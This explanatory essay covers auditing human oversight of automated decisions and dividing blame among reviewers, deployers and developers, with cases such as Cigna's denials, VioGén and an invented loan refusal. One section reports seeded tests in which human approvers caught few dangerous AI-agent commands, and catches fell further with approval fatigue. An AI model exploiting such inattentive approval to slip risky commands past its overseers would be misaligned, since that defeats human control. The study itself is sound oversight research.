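*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons for poor results. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss), or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). If we apply this loosely to the two reviewers, the ideal number of overrides is 50 for each, since there are 50 errors. All of their 30 and 94 wrong decisions come from choosing the wrong cases. Telling Reviewer B to override more or less often would not fix that.

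A combined score can hide whether people are catching wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues found that adding explanations to the AI's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). They accepted more advice overall, and since three-quarters of it was right, their score improved. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading this as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

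Benchmarks for real workplaces are scarce. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and many did tasks unrelated to their expertise. An auditor shouldn't fail a loan officer for scoring below the participants' average in one of these experiments. Colleagues with similar files and caseloads are a fairer comparison.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review time can be evidence of rubber-stamping even when nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. According to a copy of ProPublica's investigation in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025), Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months. At that pace, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours, and the 60,000 that one doctor issued in a month would have taken 20 hours.

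The average could include a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones, but it limits how many. If every careful review took at least a minute, the doctors could have carefully reviewed no more than 2% of the claims, because doing so would have used all the recorded time. The average is therefore very strong evidence that they didn't individually assess the great majority of claims, provided that Cigna's records measured all the time they spent.

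A record showing that a doctor left most files unread doesn't show that the denials were wrong. A simple rule might correctly reject most of the claims, and a medical test that isn't covered remains uncovered even if the doctor never read the file. The record also can't prove that a particular claim was among those left unread, although each claimant could fairly say that theirs probably was.

Lawyers have used the figure in roughly this way. Akin's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* reports that the plaintiffs cite the 1.2 seconds as evidence that Cigna didn't give claims the individual assessment they say California law requires. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the plaintiffs' law firm concluded that doctors could work at that speed only by confirming the software's decisions in bulk. In Becker's *Cigna sued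 following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a Cigna spokesperson called PxDx "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments" and said the press had grossly mischaracterised it.

Cigna could argue that its doctors had approved the matching rules in advance and did not need to study each file, which might be sensible for cheap, routine tests. In that case, the doctors made their assessment when they approved the rules, and the signature on van Terheyden's letter was not evidence that anyone had considered his case.

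### VioGén's 95%

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to a set of questions, and the software scores her risk from none to extreme. The score helps determine how the police protect her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers can raise the score if they see a greater danger, but that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Ten years later, Spanish officials still put the figure at about 95%, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report.

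Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, concludes from the 95% that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The EDPS says only that the figure raises questions about whether officers exercise genuine judgment. That caution is justified, because a perfectly careful officer would also keep 95% of the software's scores if the software were right 95% of the time.

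Another of the audit's findings would be better evidence. Officers raised the score in only 5% of cases, and even less often when they felt overworked, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. An officer's workload doesn't change how dangerous a woman's husband is, so officers whose judgments depend on it are probably missing some of the danger. But the evidence is thin. The auditors acknowledged that their sample was not representative. According to another report in the same database, Spain's interior ministry, which had refused them access to its data, objected that they had relied on 31 interviews when police had made more than five million assessments.

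The Times also reported that 55 of 98 women killed after an assessment had negligible or low scores. These deaths are a good reason to examine each file for danger signs that the officer could have seen. Judging the scores themselves would require knowing what share of all assessed women scored that low. If 80% did, for example, the 56% among those killed would mean that the scores partly reflected the danger. The deaths also don't show what the officers did, because even a careful officer might have seen no sign of what was coming.

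The ministry has the data for a better test. It could compare women who had the same automatic score, checking whether those whose score an officer raised suffered more violence later than the rest. If officers were noticing real danger, the women with raised scores should be at greater risk. But a higher score brings more protection, which might prevent the attacks that would have shown the officer was right. Having experts reread a random sample of files without seeing the score would avoid this problem. In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul of the programme, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

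### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running software, often ask a person's permission before each step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic thinks many of them were clicking without reading, although it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree with it. But a plan is partly a matter of taste, so the contrast doesn't prove that they approved commands without reading them.

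Anthropic then ran what amounts to a large seeded test. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

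This is far stronger evidence than the 97%, because the right answer was known in advance. With so many testers, chance could move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than usual, which may have made them careless. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't identify the rubber-stampers. Every tester may have had roughly a 14% chance of noticing, or one in seven may have read everything while the others read nothing. A deployer would address the first problem by changing the screen and the second by training or moving people. To find out which problem it has, the deployer would need several seeded cases per person.

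Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the "approval fatigue" Anthropic had earlier described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who reach 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, a deployer that asks people to approve every small step should expect them to be less attentive by the time an important one arrives.

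Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. But making the check the default is more honest than keeping a person there just to click. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Which test to run first

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. Checklists take little effort, but an organisation can meet every item on one even if its reviewers catch no errors. Experiments give real evidence but need time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the result is unclear.

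An auditor with a set of decision records can use the same approach. The table lists the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are estimates for an office of a few dozen reviewers.

| Test | Cost | Strength as evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | Minutes | Weak | Can't separate Reviewer A from Reviewer B |
| Review times and files opened | Hours | Very strong if there was no time to read, otherwise weak | A long review may still be careless |
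| Comparison during a known fault | Days | Fairly strong for a team | Needs a fault and the original output |
| Expert check of overrides and some acceptances | Weeks | Fairly strong | Experts may disagree with each other |
| First judgments on a sample | A few minutes per case, for months | Moderate for one reviewer, stronger for a team | Produces few useful disagreements |
| Seeded cases | Weeks to prepare, then little | Strong for the kinds of error included | May make reviewers more alert than usual |
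| Random assignment or hidden recommendations | Months | Strongest on whether review improves decisions | Says little about one reviewer |

An auditor should check review times and access logs first because they sometimes settle the matter in an afternoon. If a reviewer never opened the files, the auditor doesn't need seeded cases to prove that they went unread. If the times look reasonable, the next step is an expert check or, if there has been a fault, a comparison during it. Seeded cases are worth preparing when errors are rare or the harm from one is severe, because waiting for enough natural errors could take years.

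An investigator looking into one past decision can't rely on a seeded test, because a test run this month doesn't show how a caseworker behaved last March, when the caseload may have been twice as high and nobody was expecting a test. The records from the weeks around the decision are better evidence, and experts can still re-examine a random sample of them.

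## Dividing responsibility in a particular case

An audit can show whether a reviewer usually reads the files, but a complaint is about one decision. Whoever handles the complaint has to decide how much of the harm the reviewer, the deployer and the developer are each responsible for. There are three common views on how to divide this responsibility, and depending on which one is applied, the same facts can leave a loan officer with all of the blame or none of it.

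### Three views of who should answer

On the final-say view, whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. The reviewer is the only one of the three who dealt with this applicant or patient, and the last person who could have prevented the harm. A developer who wrote the software two years earlier couldn't have known about this applicant's second job. The rule is easy to apply because the reviewer's name is in the log. It also gives every reviewer a reason to check, and a reviewer who thinks a proper check is impossible can refuse to sign. Without such a rule, the reviewer could blame the software, the developer could blame the reviewer who approved its output, and the applicant might never find anyone to answer for the refusal.

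On the deployer view, the organisation is responsible because it decided how many cases the reviewer handled, what the screen showed and what happened to overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports this view with an argument from the economics of accidents that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. A bank, for example, might spend £20,000 to give 50 loan officers access to applicants' payslips, which no officer could arrange alone. The deployer can also predict many of the reviewer's errors. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", an idea close to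 Elish's moral crumple zone.

On the shared view, each party is responsible in proportion to its contribution. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) finds this approach in parts of EU law, which trace an action from developer to deployer to overseer. The economic argument also supports it, because a party that never has to pay has too little reason to prevent harm. If the bank always paid, the developer would have less reason to fix its software, and if officers were never held responsible, some would stop opening files.

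Colorado has adopted a version of the shared view for discrimination claims. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, healthcare and employment, among other fields. When an AI system has materially influenced a decision, the bill requires responsibility to be divided between deployers and developers according to their relative fault. This provision doesn't mention the individual reviewer, whose mistakes would presumably count as the deployer's. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Polk says this date depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time.

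### Authority without the means to use it

The three views are closest when an officer could open the file and had time to read it, but didn't. Few supporters of the deployer view would call that officer blameless. The views differ on whether a reviewer can be blamed when they had formal authority to override the recommendation but no practical way of knowing when to do so.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats authority as one part of a person's capacity to intervene, alongside skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. On a strict final-say view, authority alone is enough to make the reviewer responsible. A reviewer who has authority but lacks the rest is fully excused on the deployer view and partly excused on the shared view.

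Formal authority alone is not enough to blame a reviewer for the wrong decision. Defenders of the final-say view can fairly answer that nobody forced the reviewer to sign, but that doesn't show that the reviewer could have got the decision right. An officer who can't see any payslips can only override at random, and if most of the recommendations are right, random overrides will create more errors than they correct. Formal authority can still be enough to blame reviewers for signing as though they had checked, especially if they never told anyone that checking was impossible.

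Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, come closer to the final-say view for systems that decide confidently classified cases alone and pass uncertain ones to a person. If the person then makes an error that people working without AI would also have made, Qi and colleagues hold that person responsible. This is reasonable as a statement about whose decision it was, but too harsh as a rule for blame, because no human could have avoided some of those errors.

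### The "but for" test

Before a court can hold someone liable, it usually has to find that the harm would not have happened but for what they did. In the simplest version of this test, the court considers whether the harm would still have happened if the reviewer had overridden the wrong recommendation they accepted, or accepted the right one they overrode.

It is often easier to test whether an override changed the outcome than whether an acceptance did, because the log records what the system recommended. If the system recommended approving a loan and the officer refused, the applicant would have received the money without the override. After an acceptance, the investigator has to work out what the reviewer would have done instead and whether that decision would have taken effect. If a manager reversed every override, the reviewer's acceptance made no difference to the outcome.

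But almost anyone who accepted a wrong recommendation passes this simple version, including a reviewer who did everything right. For negligence, it is more useful to ask whether proper care would have prevented the harm. Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors to ask separately whether a party had failed to take care, whether the harm would have happened without that party's conduct, and whether the party could have foreseen it.

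The test is harder to apply when any reviewer in the officer's position would have accepted the recommendation. Suppose ten colleagues see the same screen and all accept. If nothing on the screen or in the file pointed to the error, a careful reviewer would have missed it too, and the officer's conduct made no difference. But all ten may be in the habit of clicking without reading. The officer should therefore be compared with a careful reviewer, because otherwise the worse an office's habits were, the easier it would be for everyone in it to escape blame. A habit that widespread is also evidence against the manager who allowed it.

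The "but for" test can also miss two failures when either alone would have had the same result. Suppose a bank has blocked its officers' access to application files, and one officer would not have opened them anyway. The officer can say that trying would have been useless, and the bank can say that access would have made no difference. Both are right, so neither failure passes the test, although together they ensured that nobody read the file.

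*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier formula that deals with this. A party's causal responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that party's conduct to make a difference. The officer's failure would have mattered if the bank had restored access, so N is 1 and the officer's score is 1/2. The bank's failure would have mattered if the officer had been willing to read, so its score is also 1/2. The scores measure causation and needn't add up to 1. Douer and Meyer think the formula has limited value for people working with AI, because it treats events as certain and assumes a known set of actions.

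Uncertainty creates a further difficulty in civil courts. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) explains that these courts generally treat whatever is more likely than not as certain, and award damages in full or not at all. An applicant may therefore get nothing if a careful officer would have had a 40% chance of catching the error, but full damages if the chance was 60%.

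### How much the reviewer adds

Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper also proposes a measure of how much a person contributes over many decisions. It is the uncertainty left in the outcome once the automation's contribution is known, divided by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

For a reviewer with the final say, Z is the final decision and Y is the recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain in advance has none. If the reviewer accepts every recommendation, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the decision, so the score is 0. If the decisions are unrelated to the recommendations, the score is 1.

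Suppose a system recommends approving half of all loans and refusing the other half, and an officer overrides equally often in both directions. Half of the final decisions will then be approvals, so the total uncertainty is one bit. If the officer overrides 2% of the recommendations, the uncertainty left is:

−0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14

| Override rate | Score |
| --- | --- |
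| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |

Someone who knew only the recommendations could predict 90% of this officer's decisions. The score is as high as 0.47 because even a few unpredictable overrides add a lot of uncertainty. It doesn't mean that the officer made 47% of the decisions or deserves 47% of the blame.

The formula does not account for whether the decisions were right, so random overrides score the same as well-chosen ones. Reviewers A and B in the audit example both overrode 5% of recommendations. If their recommendations and overrides had been evenly split, both would have scored 0.29, even though A's overrides prevented errors and B's added errors. An officer who studies every file and rightly agrees every time scores 0, the same as one who accepts every recommendation without reading the files.

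The measure is more useful for checking whether a review arrangement gives people any real influence. Douer and Meyer applied it to a model of a weapon that identifies targets but needs an operator's approval to fire. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and both had the same priorities, the operator's score fell below 0.2, which means the operator added little to the outcome despite having the final say. The calculation assumes that the operator behaves rationally and that conditions stay the same over time. But reviewers learn and get tired, so an auditor should calculate the score separately for different periods.

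### Measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared real people with the model in two experiments based on factory quality control. Participants saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it represented a sound item or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how a system had classified the item. In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. Half of the students had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one.

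The table compares the students' average contribution with the contribution of someone who combined both sources of information perfectly.

| Student's own ability | System | Ideal contribution | Measured contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Students with the hard task and the strong system contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overrated their own ability and did worse than the system would have done alone, so a large contribution is not always a good sign.

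Another 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was tuned to match the students' priorities. The other was tuned so heavily toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the sound items. Students contributed 43% with the first and 85% with the second. They were right to rely less on the system that didn't match their priorities, and a loan officer might be right to do the same with software tuned for a more cautious bank.

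The students also rated how much they had relied on each system and whether they could have done as well without it. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with average measured responsibility. The ratings depended most on how good the students thought the system was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. They judged another person's responsibility in the same situation much as they judged their own.

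This is mildly encouraging for an investigator who has to ask a reviewer "how much did you rely on the system?" But the correlation is based on only six averages, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of any one person's answer. The students had also just made 100 decisions with each system and learned the result after every one, while a caseworker trying to remember a decision from last March has much less information. The questions were about contribution, and nobody had been harmed, so the results don't show how accurately people judge their own blame.

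### Judging one decision

The average measure can't be calculated for a single event. In their 2023 paper, Douer and Meyer propose two others. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how much from the system. The second rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew and how bad each possible mistake would be.

In their example, a system classifies an item as a signal, meaning something the person should accept. The probability that the item is a signal would be about 72% based on the classification alone, and 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives about 8%, much closer to the person's own estimate, so the person supplied 79% of the information. Rejecting the item was reasonable at those odds, but it turned out to be a signal, as would happen in about 8% of such cases.

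Douer and Meyer apply the same reasoning to the Swiss bank UBS, which in 2011 reported losses of more than $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems. Its chief executive and the two heads of its equities business resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was unreasonable depends partly on how often those systems gave false alarms and how well staff could detect fraud without them.

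### An order of questions

An investigator can bring these tests together by asking five questions in order:

1. What would have been the right decision on the evidence available that day, and did the wrong one cause the harm?
2. Could a careful reviewer with the same screen, time and training have got it right?
3. What did this reviewer do, and how far did it fall short of what a careful reviewer would have done?
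4. Who set the conditions of the review, and what did they know about the effects?
5. Where did the system's error come from, if it made one, and whom did the developer warn?

Asking the first question keeps an investigator from treating every bad result as a bad decision. The second comes before the third because observers tend to blame the person nearest the harm, and a 20-second review looks careless if they don't know that the reviewer had nothing to read. The checklist for real control covers most of the second question. Audit results can help with the third, since a reviewer who catches most planted errors is less likely to have missed the error in this case through carelessness.

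For the fourth question, Qi and colleagues suggest comparing the error rate with the AI system to the rate for people working alone. If officers used to refuse 4% of good applicants and now refuse 6%, the bank's choice to use the system has added two percentage points. Qi and colleagues would reduce the blame for this increase if the system also cut costs. That seems fair when the people at risk share the savings, as patients might if a hospital treated them sooner. It is much harder to accept when the bank keeps the savings and applicants suffer the errors.

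### One refused loan, two versions

In this invented case, an agency nurse applies to a bank for an £8,000 loan to replace her car. She earns enough to qualify, but the bank refuses her, so she borrows elsewhere and pays £1,200 more in interest.

In the first version, the system overlooks one of her two monthly payslips and recommends refusal. The loan officer sees a score and a short summary but can't open the file, because the bank removed officers' access during a software change six weeks earlier. The officer has reported this in writing and received no reply. The officer accepts the recommendation after 20 seconds. The developer has known about the payslip error for three months and has told none of its customers.

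The refusal was wrong and caused the loss. A careful colleague could not have found the missing payslip from that screen, even with an hour to look, so the 20 seconds made no difference. The officer kept signing decisions without being able to check them, but had at least told the bank. The bank knew that its officers couldn't check anything and did nothing. The developer made the original error and kept quiet about it.

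In the second version, the system counts both payslips and correctly recommends approval. The officer opens the file and phones the hospital the nurse named as her employer. The hospital has no record of her as an employee, because the agency employs her. The officer writes this down and refuses the loan after a 14-minute review. The agency's name is on the payslips, but the officer doesn't notice it. Under the bank's guide, officers must phone the employer named on the form, and the guide has nothing about agency staff.

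This time the override caused the loss, since the nurse would have had the loan without it. The officer exercised real judgment and had a sensible reason for concern. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications like this, 50 list a false job and 950 are honest. Employers deny knowing 40 of the 50 dishonest applicants and 10 of the 950 honest ones. An applicant whose employer denies knowing them is then 80% likely to have listed a false job. If approving a dishonest applicant costs the bank the full £8,000, the expected cost of approval is £6,400. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant and the bank £2,000 between them, the expected cost of refusal is £400.

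Refusing was therefore much more reasonable than approving. But the officer made a small mistake by not asking the nurse to explain. Asking might have cost £15 in staff time and settled the matter.

Douer and Meyer's measure of reasonableness gives a score here that depends on the units used for costs. It compares the chosen action with the best one by raising the number e to the power of each action's value. Refusing instead of asking scores 0.68 out of 1 if the investigator enters the costs in thousands of pounds, but almost 0 if they enter the same costs in pounds. The expected costs themselves are a better guide.

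The table shows how each view would divide the blame.

| View | Version | Reviewer | Deployer | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final say | Accepted without the file | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Final say | Overrode after a check | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Deployer | Accepted without the file | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Deployer | Overrode after a check | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shared | Accepted without the file | 5% | 55% | 40% |
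| Shared | Overrode after a check | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The shared figures are judgments, and another investigator could reasonably move some of them by 10 or 20 points. In the first version, the bank bears more responsibility than the developer because blocking officers' access to the files left them unable to catch any kind of error. If the officer had never reported the problem, 15% would be a fairer share for the officer than 5%. In the second version, the developer bears no responsibility because its system was right.

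The final-say and deployer views give the same answer in both versions, even though the officer's conduct differs. The shared view is better for judging blame because its answer changes with what each party knew and could do. But it makes the more conscientious review look far worse, assigning 60% of the responsibility to the officer who made the phone call and 5% to the one who accepted the recommendation without the file.

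The percentages are misleading because there is much less blame to divide in the second version. If the total blame were 80 points in the first version and 10 in the second, the officer would get four points in the first and six in the second. An investigator who reports shares of blame should therefore also say how serious the failures were.

### Who pays and what has to change

Who pays depends on the law as well as on blame. Assume the law lets the nurse claim her £1,200 in the first version, and a court adopts the shared figures. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only for its own share: £60 from the officer, £660 from the bank and £480 from the developer. In practice the bank would probably pay the officer's £60 too, since employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence.

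Under joint and several liability, the nurse could collect the full £1,200 from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, one defendant is also 1% at fault, and the other is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the first defendant alone, which matters if the second has no money. Some US states apply this rule only to a defendant who bears most of the fault.

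The claimant's own fault can also affect her damages. In the second version, the nurse named the hospital as her employer instead of the agency. If a court held the officer negligent and the nurse 10% at fault, comparative negligence would reduce her £1,200 to £1,080. She would get nothing in the few places that keep the older rule of contributory negligence. If the court decided that the officer hadn't been negligent, she might have no claim, though the bank could still apologise and offer her the loan.

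The deployer view is more convincing as a rule about who should pay than as one about who is to blame. The nurse can easily find the bank, which can afford to pay her. The bank can then try to recover the developer's share, which the two companies may already have agreed on in their contract. In discrimination cases, Colorado voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's wrongdoing.

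European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which treat AI systems as products. According to Bauer, a court may presume that a product was defective or that it caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The rules will help an injured patient more than someone refused a loan, because they don't cover purely financial losses.

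The bank also has to repair the process, even if nobody deserves much blame. In the first version, it should restore access to the files and recheck every refusal that the payslip error could have affected, while the developer warns its other customers. The bank should give the nurse's case a proper second review. When someone asks to have a decision reconsidered, the Colorado General Assembly requires a reviewer who considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. An officer would need the file to meet that requirement.

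In the second version, the bank should add agency staff to its guide and tell officers to ask the applicant before refusing over an unverified job. The bank knows these changes are needed because the officer wrote down the phone call. Disciplining the officer for the call would discourage colleagues from making similar ones. The changes don't depend on whether the bank's share of the blame is 40% or 55%, so it can start on them before the legal dispute is settled.
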